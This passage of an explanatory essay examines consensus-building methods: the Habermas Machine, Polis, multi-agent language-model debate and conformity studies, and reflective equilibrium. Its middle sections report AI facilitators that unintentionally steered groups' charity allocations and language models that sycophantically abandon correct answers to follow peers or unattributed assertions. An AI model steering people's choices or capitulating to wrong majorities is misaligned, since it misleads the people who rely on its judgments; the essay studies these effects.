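This is a partial rerun test, and the groups did better on it than Sherif's groups in the dark room, which settled on different norms. But the groups all used the same machine, which could itself have pushed them in the same direction. Tessler and colleagues checked for this by testing whether groups whose statements leaned further toward "agree" also moved further that way, and found no significant relationship. However, their check relies on differences between statements, so it would miss a bias that affected every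 group equally. Repeating the assembly with a different model would be a better check.

The accuracy test doesn't apply directly, because nobody can look up whether the voting age should be 16. But many political opinions rest on factual beliefs, which the system does not check. Researchers could give one member of a group an important fact and see whether it reaches the final statement and changes anyone's mind. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) reports an experiment in which an AI facilitator for group decisions mainly affected what information entered the discussion, not what people then did with it.

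None of the seven experiments included a false-feedback test, in which a group would see a statement based on invented opinions. Delphi panels moved toward invented ratings, so people might move toward an invented common position too. The comparison of statements with and without critiques shows that participants could, on average, tell when a statement had taken their objections into account, but both versions drew on the group's real opinions.

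The system does fairly well on one part of the private retest, because participants gave all their ratings alone and had little reason to pretend to agree. But they gave their final ratings immediately after the session, and no later survey checked whether the shifts lasted. Asking the assembly's members again about an earlier week's questions would have been a simple way to find out.

### What Habermas required of a consensus

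Habermas argued that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free discussion. The discussion must include everyone with something relevant to contribute and give them all an equal chance to speak. Participants must also be sincere and free from coercion, so that only the better argument persuades them. By this standard, a unanimous group may still lack a valid consensus if its members agreed out of fatigue or because an organizer steered them toward agreement.

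The critics mainly object that users of the Habermas Machine never argue with one another. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, adds that the designers misunderstood the role of agreement in Habermas's theory. Habermas requires people to be open to agreement but not to reach it, and in a 2022 article he even calls consensus "unattainable". The result, the procedure and the choice of topics must all remain open to challenge. In the experiments, a language model generated the questions from examples the designers had written, and the designers removed questions they thought might provoke offensive comments.

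Palomo Hernández also claims that the machine can't end a discussion without an agreement. This overstates the problem, because participants can reject every statement, and a statement can record that the group remains divided. But the system does select statements for their expected support. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's similar objection that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in reasoning together.

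Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, objects in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that Tessler and colleagues did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another. Without this measurement, it is hard to know whether the system resolved a disagreement or created an "illusion of consensus" by finding wording that hid it. Sætra also worries that people will examine a text less critically if they believe a machine is neutral.

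Tessler and several co-authors addressed such objections in an essay for a 2025 workshop on AI and democratic freedoms. They concede that people who never meet may miss a chance to build trust and empathy. But participants also avoid the pressure to say what others want to hear, and in surveys during the original experiments, they almost never reported feeling pushed toward a view. The essay leaves open the empirical question of whether good proposals need personal contact. It also proposes adding expert information, letting participants correct the model's predictions of their preferences, and giving human mediators the machine's drafts to edit.

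The most important part of the reply is its definition of common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. Under this definition, the machine's statements are non-binding proposals for further debate. This answers the charge that the system closes off disagreement, at least if the people running it treat its statements as proposals. But it also makes the system's main achievement more modest, because high endorsement then shows that a group has found a text it can work from. That is less than the paper's suggestion that deliberation "genuinely aided the emergence of shared perspectives".

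The asymmetry between the participants and the machine remains despite this reply. Monti argues that chatbots influence how people make up their minds without being partners in the exchange. A human opponent who gives way after hearing a critique may have been persuaded by it, whereas the Habermas Machine revises a statement because the revision is likely to win more support.

AI can also prepare people to argue with each other instead of replacing the argument. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Revel (2026) assigned 1,173 Americans to 391 small groups. Before the discussion, some reflected on the topic with a chatbot that asked questions without recommending a position, some reflected alone, and some did neither. Groups that had used the chatbot scored higher on an index of discussion quality, which covers such things as justifying claims and respecting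 counterarguments. The effect was modest, at 0.31 standard deviations compared with no reflection and 0.27 compared with reflecting alone, but it was largest in groups that disagreed. The index is closer to Habermas's concern than a count of people who endorse a text, because it measures how people argue.

### AI facilitators that steer

In 2025, Palomo Hernández noted that only the design team had tested the Habermas Machine so far. Later experiments used other systems, so they are not replications, but they show that Sætra's worry about neutrality was reasonable.

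*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies from November 2025 in which groups of three discussed how to divide real donations among charities. Each person privately proposed a division, chatted with the others for five minutes and then proposed a division again. In the larger study, 225 groups did this once without help, once with an AI facilitator that summarized the discussion, and once with an AI facilitator that asked questions when it detected problems such as premature agreement.

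Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. Agreement was already high without them, which left little room for improvement. The experimenters had also told participants that closer agreement would give their group more influence over the donations, so people had a reason to compromise with or without a facilitator.

The facilitators did change what the groups chose. The average share for one charity, the Global Fund for Women, was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioning facilitator and 3.8 points lower with the summarizing one. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis, which involved 18 comparisons across nine charities and two facilitators. But both p-values were below 0.001, and the probability of getting even one that low by chance in 18 comparisons is less than 2%.

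The transcripts suggest that anchoring was involved. The facilitators often restated a division that one participant had proposed, which could make an unusual proposal more prominent and make it seem official. Nobody had instructed the facilitators to favor or oppose a charity. An evaluator who looked only at how closely people agreed would have missed the effect.

Asking the participants would not have revealed it either. Most preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but contributions were about as unequal as before and the humans sent slightly fewer messages. This makes the Habermas Machine's surveys less reassuring, because people can sincerely report that nobody pushed them even when a summary has influenced their final views.

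General-purpose language models may also represent minority opinions less well than the Habermas Machine seemed to. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had several models summarize 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. Every model's summaries got lower representation scores for people who considered their opinion a minority one. Both findings can be true because the Habermas Machine combined five opinions at a time and then collected critiques, while these models compressed a thousand opinions into a summary.

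The Habermas Machine's designers recognize that larger groups could produce bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among those groups. People could inspect the statement at every stage. However, if 100 people shared an unusual view and sat one to a table, every first-stage statement might omit it.

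Using AI may also affect who takes part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found in a survey experiment that people were less willing to join a discussion run with AI than one run by humans, and expected its quality to be lower. If those people stay away, an AI-mediated assembly will overrepresent people comfortable with the technology, which would be a particular problem when the topic is AI.

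### Polis and statements that opposing groups accept

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) distinguishes AI that discovers consensus among positions people already hold from AI that generates consensus statements, as the Habermas Machine does. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes an open-source platform of the same name that looks for existing consensus. Participants write short comments and vote on other people's, but nobody drafts a joint text or asks anyone to revise an opinion.

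*Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) explains how Polis puts votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each comment. A statistical method called principal component analysis reduces the table to a two-dimensional map, on which people who voted alike appear close together. A clustering algorithm then divides the people on the map into opinion groups. Polis can show which comments divide these groups and which ones they agree on.

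To find shared comments, Polis first estimates the chance that a random member of each group would agree with a comment. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a guide by the nonprofit behind Polis, gives the estimate as

(number who agree + 1) / (number of votes + 2).

The added numbers set the estimate to 1/2 when nobody has voted and keep a few early votes from pushing it to 0 or 1. Polis multiplies all the groups' estimates to get the comment's group-informed consensus. Suppose one group casts 98 votes on each of two comments and a smaller group casts 18.

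| | Larger group | Smaller group | Group-informed consensus | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment A | 89 agree: 90/100 = 0.90 | 3 agree: 4/20 = 0.20 | 0.18 | 79% |
| Comment B | 69 agree: 70/100 = 0.70 | 13 agree: 14/20 = 0.70 | 0.49 | 71% |

A simple majority vote would favor comment A. Polis ranks B far higher because both groups support it. Under this rule, a large group can't create a consensus by outvoting a small one. Remesh, a similar platform, scores a comment by its approval in the group that likes it least, which would also put B first.

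The result depends on where the algorithm draws the boundaries between groups. If it treated all these voters as one group, comment A would score 93/118, or 0.79, and B only 83/118, or 0.70. The score would no longer reflect the smaller group's opposition to A, even though nobody had changed their vote. Comments with few votes can also score surprisingly high. With two groups, a comment with no votes starts at 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25, which is higher than comment A's score.

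Apparent agreement can also come from choosing the best results out of many. Suppose both groups are evenly divided on each of 200 comments, and ten random members of each group vote on each one. The chance that at least seven of the ten agree with a given comment is about 17% in one group and 3% in both. About six of the 200 comments would therefore seem to have at least 70% support in both groups by luck. An organizer could check those six by asking new members of each group to vote on them.

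Even when people really share an opinion, it may be too broad to reveal much about the dispute, as with some of the COVID-19 panel's statements. A report that lists only such opinions will make a divided community look united. The Computational Democracy Project itself names "engineering false consensus" as a danger, and Polis can report divisive comments alongside shared ones. *Computing Consensus* (2026), a critical study of Polis, argues that the technologists behind the platform are also promoting a particular idea of what democracy is.

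Polis doesn't fully escape social influence either. The Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis, acknowledges in *Criticisms of the Methodology* that participants may see some or all of the results while they are still voting. That is group feedback, even though nobody asks them to reconsider. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* cites a finding that showing people accurately what others think increased agreement between political parties. The paper interprets this as correcting false beliefs about opponents, which would make the agreement real. But the same information could make people conform, especially if the sample or the clusters were misleading.

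These concerns matter less when the results only start a discussion. The Computational Democracy Project reports that organizers who use Polis usually pass both the shared and the divisive statements on to citizens or decision-makers for further dialogue. It says organizers have used Polis with groups of 40 to 40,000 people. In Taiwan, Polis informed national rules on ride-sharing.

Discussion after voting may not bring people much closer. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports on field studies with vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation process, and Kultur Komitee, another participatory project. In a deliberation on AI policy, a consensus index rose from 0.44 to 0.47 on whether developers must answer for harm from AI-generated content, and from 0.41 to 0.43 on whether governments should keep AI from reinforcing stereotypes. These changes are so small that showing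 discussion caused them would require a no-feedback control. On whether the market should determine AI's effects on industry, 30% of participants changed their opinion, but the group remained highly polarized.

All these systems still require people to read, write and vote. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf instead. A private retest would then have to be done with the people themselves, to see whether they accept what their representatives agreed to. This is especially important because *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) suggests that such groups can agree more than the humans they stand in for.

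## Language models that debate until they agree

In multi-agent debate, several language models, or several copies of one model, answer a question separately, read one another's answers and usually the reasoning behind them, and answer again. After a set number of rounds, the organizer takes the most common answer. Researchers can repeat these debates thousands of times on questions with known answers, which makes controls much easier to run than with human panels.

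### The early case for debate

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Du, Li and colleagues ran debates among copies of the model behind ChatGPT. One problem asked for the total number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first copy guessed 40 rubies and answered 225. The second correctly worked out 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595. After reading this solution, the first copy corrected the number of rubies but not the number of emeralds and answered 560. In the next round it also answered 595.

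The table shows how often each method gave the right answer.

| Method | Arithmetic | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| One copy that reviews its own answer | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Majority vote of three copies | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Debate among three copies | 81.8% | 85.0% |

Debate beat the vote by 13 points on arithmetic but by only four on school mathematics, where the margin of error was also about four points. The debaters had the advantage of answering repeatedly, while each voter answered once. But Du and colleagues also found debates in which the group reached the right answer after every copy had first given a wrong one, which a vote on the first answers could not have done.

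### Voting without debating

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the benefit of having several answers from the benefit of exchanging them. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks (standard test sets). The table gives the average accuracy for two such models.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
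| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting accounted for most of the gain, and longer debates did worse. In some cases, though, debate beat voting alone. When copies of Qwen took on roles such as doctor and psychologist, they answered 84.2% of medical questions correctly after two rounds of debate, compared with 82.4% by voting alone.

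Choi and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model in which each copy's belief works like an urn of balls.

1. Each of five copies has an urn with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one. It answers by drawing a ball and putting it back, so it is right 60% of the time.
2. Every copy sees all five answers, including its own, and adds one ball to its urn for each.
3. On average, three of the five answers are right. The urn then holds an average of six right balls out of ten, so the expected chance of a right answer is still 60%.

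The same holds for other numbers. If an urn has S balls, a share p of them right, and its owner sees N answers that are each right with probability p, the expected new share is (pS + pN)/(S + N), which is p. A process like this, whose expected next value always equals its current value, is called a martingale. A single debate can still change the chance, which rises to 70% if four of the five first answers are right and falls to 40% if only one is.

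A vote on the five copies' first answers is right 68% of the time, because independent errors partly cancel. After one round of debate, a vote is right about 67% of the time. The copies are as accurate on average as before, but they now tend to be right or wrong together.

This model assumes that the copies only count answers, so a good argument has no effect. The theorem shows that debate can't help models that behave this way, but it leaves open whether real language models do. Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of the five copies stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the model predicts. Arithmetic is a partial exception. Qwen's copies got 99% right by voting but 67% after five rounds of debate, which is worse than the 81% that one copy managed alone. Debate seems to have done harm there, because if the copies had only drifted into agreement, the group should have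 been about as accurate as one copy.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents this argument alongside a theorem by Hu and colleagues, which gives conditions under which debate beats a majority vote. The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about what models take from one another's answers. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a step to the urn model in which each copy privately critiques what it has read before updating. If these critiques favor the right answer on average, the expected belief in it rises. Whether debate helps then depends on whether reading arguments moves real models toward the right answer.

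### Reconsidering, copying and being persuaded

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* with five copies of GPT-4o on 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic and professional subjects. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the other copies' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasoning. All three conditions started from the same first answer, so the researchers could sort the 5,200 cases by what it took to change that answer.

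| What it took to change the answer | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Seeing peers' reasoning as well | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

In 37% of cases, the copy changed its answer without seeing anyone else's. Without this control, researchers would have credited many of those changes to the debate, as RAND's researchers might have done without their no-feedback groups. The rate varied by model, from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus. It also depends on how the instruction is worded. On another benchmark, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

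The third row covers the cases that look most like persuasion, and in these the reasoning did slightly more harm than good. Across all the questions, reading one another's reasoning made the group no more accurate than reconsidering alone. A majority vote was right on 76.2% of the questions at first, and on 77.35% both after the copies reconsidered alone and after they read one another's reasoning, which required processing 57% more text. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning corrected 107 group answers and made 107 others wrong.

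There was still some pull toward the truth, as Dalkey had found with students. Hao and colleagues found that, after allowing for how many peers supported the first answer, copies with wrong answers switched to an available right one 33% of the time, while copies with right answers switched to a wrong one 24% of the time. But about half of the copies that were wrong and kept their answer when reconsidering alone had no peer with the right answer. When the researchers controlled the answers of four peers, accuracy was 6% with no correct peer, 14% with one correct peer and three wrong ones, 61% with two correct and 89% with three.

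Arguments can also make models more likely to adopt a wrong answer. In cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, the model adopted a peer's wrong answer 64% of the time when it saw only the answer and 87% of the time when it also saw a plausible argument for it. DeepSeek and Qwen models also followed wrong answers more often when they saw such arguments.

### Unanimity after one round

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven providers judge whether computer programs were correct, and determined which were correct by running extensive tests. After judging alone, each model saw the other six models' verdicts and up to 400 characters of reasoning from each. The share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round and to 99.3% after three.

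Accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. The panel's majority was wrong on 24 programs at first, but at least one model disagreed on 16 of these, which could have prompted an organizer to check them. After three rounds, the panel was wrong on 22 programs and unanimous on all of them. One model that had correctly found a bug switched to the majority's answer, writing, "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

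Shu then repeated the first round of debate with different feedback. The table shows the share of unanimous verdicts on the 280 programs that could be compared across all conditions.

| What the models saw before judging again | Unanimous |
|---|---|
| First judgments, before any second look | 43.2% |
| Only a request to look again | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2% |
| Peers' real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% |
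| Peers' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

Most of the agreement appeared without any contact between the models, so it must have come from the programs, the request to look again, and whatever tendencies the models shared. The random verdicts, which served as a false-feedback test, produced less agreement than no feedback at all, but 89.5% of the models that changed their verdict moved toward the random majority. So peers' verdicts strongly affected which way models moved, even though they added little to the number that moved.

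These figures overrepresent easy cases. Shu could follow only 291 of the 600 programs through every round, because on the rest at least one model gave a response that the software couldn't read as a verdict. The panel had initially split four to three on more than a quarter of the lost programs, compared with 3% of those that remained. One model caused most of the losses, and without it unanimity still rose from 55% to 95% in one round. Similarly, in a smaller test on mathematics problems, unanimity rose from 74% to 97% and the number of unanimous errors rose from one to seven.

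### When to withhold a decision

Many debate systems stop and act as soon as the models agree. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured the risk that the models agree on a wrong answer, using three different models and 4,158 MMLU-Pro questions. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and on 469 of these (23.9%) all three ended up giving the same wrong answer. The share was 12% in mathematics and 35% in law.

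On the other 2,195 questions, the models agreed from the start, and they ended up unanimously wrong on only 117, about 5%. Agreement before a debate was a much better sign of accuracy than agreement reached through one, just as close first-round answers were for RAND's students. Some of this difference would exist even if debate did no harm, because models tend to disagree on harder questions.

Wang and colleagues propose a rule for deciding when to act on the models' answer and when to ask a person.

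1. Each model gives a probability for every option, and the system averages them.
2. On practice questions with known answers, the organizer finds a cutoff that the right answer's average probability reaches at least 95% of the time.
3. On a new question, the system keeps every option that reaches the cutoff. It acts if exactly one remains and otherwise passes the question to a person.

Suppose the models give option A an average probability of 96% and option C 3%. In mathematics, the cutoff after debate was 26%, so only A would remain and the system would act on it. In law, the cutoff was 0.3%, so both options would remain and a person would decide. The cutoff in law had to be that low because the models sometimes gave the right answer almost no probability.

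The rule withheld a decision on 81.9% of the unanimous errors, but also on 31.9% of the unanimous right answers. In mathematics, it withheld a decision on only 11% of the errors. A simpler rule, which acts only when the top option has an average probability of at least 95%, did nearly as well overall, withholding a decision on 79.4% of errors and 26.8% of right answers. But the more complicated rule guarantees that the right answer is among the remaining options about 95% of the time, if new questions resemble the practice ones. Neither rule can be checked on questions of value.

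When a debate ends in a split, the organizer can overrule the majority. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, had three models debate 1,754 questions for two rounds. The models ended two against one on 686 of them, and the lone model was right 25.5% of the time. Always siding with it would have lowered overall accuracy by 19 percentage points. GPT-4o, judging from the whole debate, corrected 70 wrong answers but changed 94 right answers to wrong ones.

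A small statistical program did better by using data on how the models had argued, such as whether the minority kept its position or brought in new information. It corrected 39 wrong answers and changed nine right ones to wrong, a gain of 1.7 points. The gain may be smaller on new questions, because He and colleagues chose how cautious the program should be separately for each benchmark, using the same results on which they scored it.

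He and colleagues' panel still disagreed on 39% of questions after two rounds, while Shu's was almost unanimous after one. One possible reason is that He and colleagues instructed one model to resist conformity. Disagreement can survive a debate, but an organizer who wants to use it as a warning should record it before the models see one another's answers.

### Shared errors and training to agree

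He and colleagues attribute many wrong majorities to language models being trained on similar text. Models that learned the same misconception will make the same mistake without influencing each other, and another model brought in as a judge may share that misconception. Shu cites Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which found that correlated errors leave a panel of models with far fewer effective votes than members.

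A standard formula shows how this can happen. If n judges make errors of equal variance, and each pair of errors has a correlation of r, the average of their judgments is as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, this comes to two. Debate makes the problem worse by giving the judges even more in common, but much of the correlation can be there before they exchange a word.

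Training may also make models too ready to give way. Du and colleagues found the models relatively "agreeable" and suggested this came from training to follow instructions or to earn good ratings from people. When they prompted the models to be more stubborn, debates lasted longer and ended in better answers. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that models trained on human feedback tend to match the views of the person they are talking to. This tendency plausibly extends to agreeing with other models' answers, but testing that would require comparing versions of one model with and without such training.

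### Where the comparison with people fails

Researchers often describe these results as conformity and cite Asch, though his students faced other people. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) found that much of the effect in language models remains when there is no speaker. Six small models answered a question and then read six lines asserting whichever wrong answer they had rated most likely. Hu and Qu varied only who seemed to be asserting it.

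| Text shown before the second answer | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six assertions with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same assertions from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same assertions from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Attributing the claim to people made the models slightly less likely to follow it. Among humans, conformity depends heavily on who is speaking. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) describes a version of Asch's experiment in which public conformity was 58% when the pressure came from the participant's own group and 8% when it came from outsiders.

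The models' behavior resembles anchoring more than fear of dissent, although they may also treat any text they receive as evidence. Neither explanation accounts for the models abandoning 25.7% of their initially right answers when the six lines repeated the right answer without naming a speaker.

Social cues can also lead models to agree. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) told six models that they preferred an apple to a banana as a room decoration, or the reverse, and that others in the group disagreed. Four models went along with the others more often when told that their vote would be public, and five did when told that it would affect their later evaluation. The question had no right answer, so the models weren't learning a fact from the others.

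This looks like normative influence, but the models may only be imitating how people behave in such meetings, which they could have learned from human writing. They also had little to give up, since the experimenters had assigned their preferences.

In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), every model conformed to its peers to some extent, but ten peers often moved a model no further than five did. The models readily adopted wording close to their own but hardly moved toward distant alternatives. The paper suggests that a few agents could therefore lead a model a long way through a series of small, plausible steps.

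The private retest also means something different for a language model. A person asked alone a week later remembers the discussion, but a model asked in a new conversation normally has no record of the debate. It will therefore tend to give its original answer, whether the debate gave it a good reason to change or only repeated pressure. A more useful retest would give the model the strongest argument from the debate without saying how many others accepted it.

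### Keeping answers independent

Debate is most likely to correct errors when at least one model has the right answer and the others can recognize it, as with the gems. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, tried to create these conditions. They generated more answers than they needed and started the debate with the most varied selection. They also trained models to report confidence scores that matched their accuracy and to take the others' scores into account. These methods beat ordinary debate and majority voting on six benchmarks.

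Starting a debate with varied answers can remove a majority for the correct one. Suppose seven of ten answers are 12, which is correct, and the others are 15, 18 and 20. A varied selection of five might contain 12 twice and each wrong answer once, so 12 no longer has a majority. The models then have to identify the correct answer by evaluating the reasoning or using reliable confidence scores. If they can do neither, a vote on all ten answers would have been better.

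Other designs limit what the models see. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, train a separate program to choose which peers' answers each model reads, and reward it when the debate ends in the right answer. They report higher accuracy with less text.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues studied a harder kind of question: which member of a team of AI agents had caused the team to fail. The agents did best when each reviewed the record independently, then voted in private. This beat a single outside model in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. When the agents read one another's reviews before voting, they tended to converge on the same member, which was often not at fault. Letting them question each other broke up this agreement but did not restore accuracy.

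Researchers have also run panels of language models as Delphi studies. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) ends after a fixed number of rounds whether or not the panel agrees. Holdouts therefore can't prolong the exercise, and the models don't tire of it, which removes two of the pressures Sackman saw in human panels.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses 50 virtual experts, all copies of GPT-4o-mini, with 40 roles such as macroeconomist or technology futurist. The paper credits the variety of roles with making the forecasts more accurate and robust, but a role changes only a copy's instructions, not what it learned in training. If the copies' errors had a correlation of 0.44, the panel would provide little more information than two independent forecasters. Repeating the study with models from other developers would show how much the panel's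 consensus depends on GPT-4o-mini.

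## Reflective equilibrium: one person revising moral beliefs until they fit

A person can also go through repeated rounds of judgment alone, comparing their beliefs with each other instead of with a panel's answers. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described such a procedure in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) to explain what justifies the rules of logic. People give up a rule if it permits an inference they refuse to accept, and they give up an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to change. John Rawls applied the idea to morality in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person compares their judgments about particular cases with general principles, revises whichever seems less secure, and continues until the two fit together. Rawls called the end point reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the procedure is now the dominant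 method in moral and political philosophy.

Someone reflecting alone faces no pressure to agree with a majority. But their first judgment can still anchor the next one, and they can resolve every conflict among their beliefs even if all of those beliefs are false.

### An example in three rounds

Rawls wanted people to begin with considered judgments, which they make when they know the relevant facts, are calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. They could discard judgments they had little confidence in. Suppose Dora is confident of two judgments. The first is that if a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, she may switch it to a side track where it will kill one. The second is that she may not push a man off a footbridge into its path, even if his body would stop it and save the five.

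1. Dora first tries the principle that people should always save the greatest number. It fits her judgment about the switch but would require her to push the man. She is much surer that pushing him is wrong than she is of the principle, so she drops the principle.
2. She then tries the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect. This fits both judgments. But she thinks of a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas whose fumes would kill a sixth. That death would be a side effect, yet making the gas seems wrong to her. She adopts a new principle: people may turn an existing danger toward fewer people, but may not create a new danger or put someone in the way of an existing one.
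3. Dora now imagines pulling a lever that drops the man through a trapdoor in front of the boxcar. Her first reaction is that this would be acceptable, but her principle forbids it. She can't see why it should matter whether she touches him, so this time she gives up the judgment and keeps the principle.

Her beliefs now fit together. But if she had thought of the trapdoor before the footbridge, saving the greatest number would have fitted her reactions to both the switch and the trapdoor. She might then have decided that her reluctance to push the man off the footbridge was mere squeamishness, again because touching him shouldn't matter, and she would have accepted making the gas too. With the same first reactions and the same view about touching, she would have reached the opposite conclusion about three of the four cases.

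### Adding background theories

Norman Daniels (1979) described a more demanding version in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics*. In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person looks for principles that match their initial judgments and makes only small corrections. In the wide version, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about such things as human psychology, what a person is and what morality is for. Dora might ask psychologists why the trapdoor feels less bad than pushing, or study theories of rights that explain why redirecting a danger differs from creating one. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider every relevant principle and argument, so in practice the wide version is an ideal to work toward.

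Daniels added an independence constraint, which requires the background theories to support the principles for reasons beyond the judgments those principles already match. If Dora believes a theory of rights only because it implies that pushing the man is wrong, the theory gives her principle no further support. She would be counting one judgment twice, as Ben did when he averaged in Ana's estimate again.

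### What a good fit is evidence of

*What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a set of notes for a Harvard seminar, distinguishes three meanings of the term: a state of someone's beliefs, a method of doing philosophy, and a theory of what justifies beliefs. Dora has used the method and reached the state, but she needs the theory to conclude that her beliefs are justified. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says the best end point is reached when people are no longer inclined to revise anything because they find their beliefs, taken together, the most credible. This resembles the rule of stopping a Delphi when answers are stable. Stability shows that Dora has finished revising, but other people still need a reason to think she has revised in the right direction.

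One reason could be that coherence is itself evidence. The philosopher C. I. Lewis (1946) compared coherent beliefs to unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Suppose two witnesses pick the same person out of ten equally likely suspects. Each witness picks the culprit 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. The chance that they have picked the culprit is

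0.3² / (0.3² + 9 × (0.7/9)²) = 62%.

Two poor witnesses are fairly convincing when they agree. But if each picks the culprit only 10% of the time, they are guessing, and the person they agree on still has a 10% chance of being the culprit. If the second witness copies a first witness who is right 30% of the time, the chance is 30%.

By this reasoning, agreement among Dora's judgments supports them only if each has some credibility of its own and they are at least partly independent. Her revisions weaken the evidence further. She built her principle to fit the switch, the footbridge and the gas, so its agreement with them is unsurprising. The trapdoor was the first new case, and her reaction to it contradicted the principle until she changed it. She may have been right to change it, but she can't count the trapdoor as a success for the principle. The evidence for the principle would be stronger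 if it matched her reactions to many cases she had not used to build it.

### Organizing prejudice

Richard Brandt (1979) argued in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* that nobody had given a reason to think that the moral beliefs people hold more confidently are more credible. If they are not, reflective equilibrium may be only a coherent fiction. A slaveholder could believe that some people are born to serve, adopt principles that fit this belief, and support them with theories of race written by other slaveholders. Even wide reflective equilibrium might not help, because the background theories could come from the same prejudice as the belief.

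In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Peter Singer gave a reason to distrust some moral judgments. People could kill each other by pushing throughout human evolution, but diverting a boxcar with a switch became possible only recently. Singer thought this explained why pushing provokes a stronger emotional response, and he saw no moral significance in the difference. If he is right, Dora's confidence about the footbridge, which made her reject her first principle, is a product of her ancestors' circumstances.

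Psychologists have found people both defending such reactions and correcting them. *The Philosopher in the Theater* (Cushman and Greene, 2011) describes experiments by Jonathan Haidt in which people condemned sex between siblings because it could harm any children. When told that the sister was infertile, they kept the judgment, looked for another reason, and eventually said they just knew it was wrong. But in other research, people who noticed that they had judged harming someone by pushing more harshly than harming them by indirect force often decided that the difference was irrelevant. The second group did what Rawls recommended, while the first changed its reasons and largely kept its conclusion.

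Defenders have two main replies. Some, including Baumberger and Brun, accept that coherence is not enough and require that enough of a person's commitments be credible independently of how well they fit together. This meets the condition that the witnesses illustrate, but defenders must then explain where the credibility comes from. Daniels thought it was too early to reject moral judgments for lack of such an explanation. People had reason to trust their eyes before theories of light and vision allowed them to explain why eyesight is usually reliable. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people could always test their eyesight by reaching for what they saw.

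The other reply is that wide reflective equilibrium can absorb the criticism. If Singer is right about evolution, Dora should add his theory to her background theories and trust her reaction to the footbridge less. Singer objected that a method flexible enough to absorb every criticism is close to empty. T. M. Scanlon conceded much of this but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, argued that the method still forbids anyone to declare a class of judgments justified before reflection begins, or to exclude one from reflection. That is a real restriction, but it doesn't tell Dora how much to discount her reaction, so two people could accept Singer's theory and correct for it by different amounts.

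### Different end points and unreasonable beginnings

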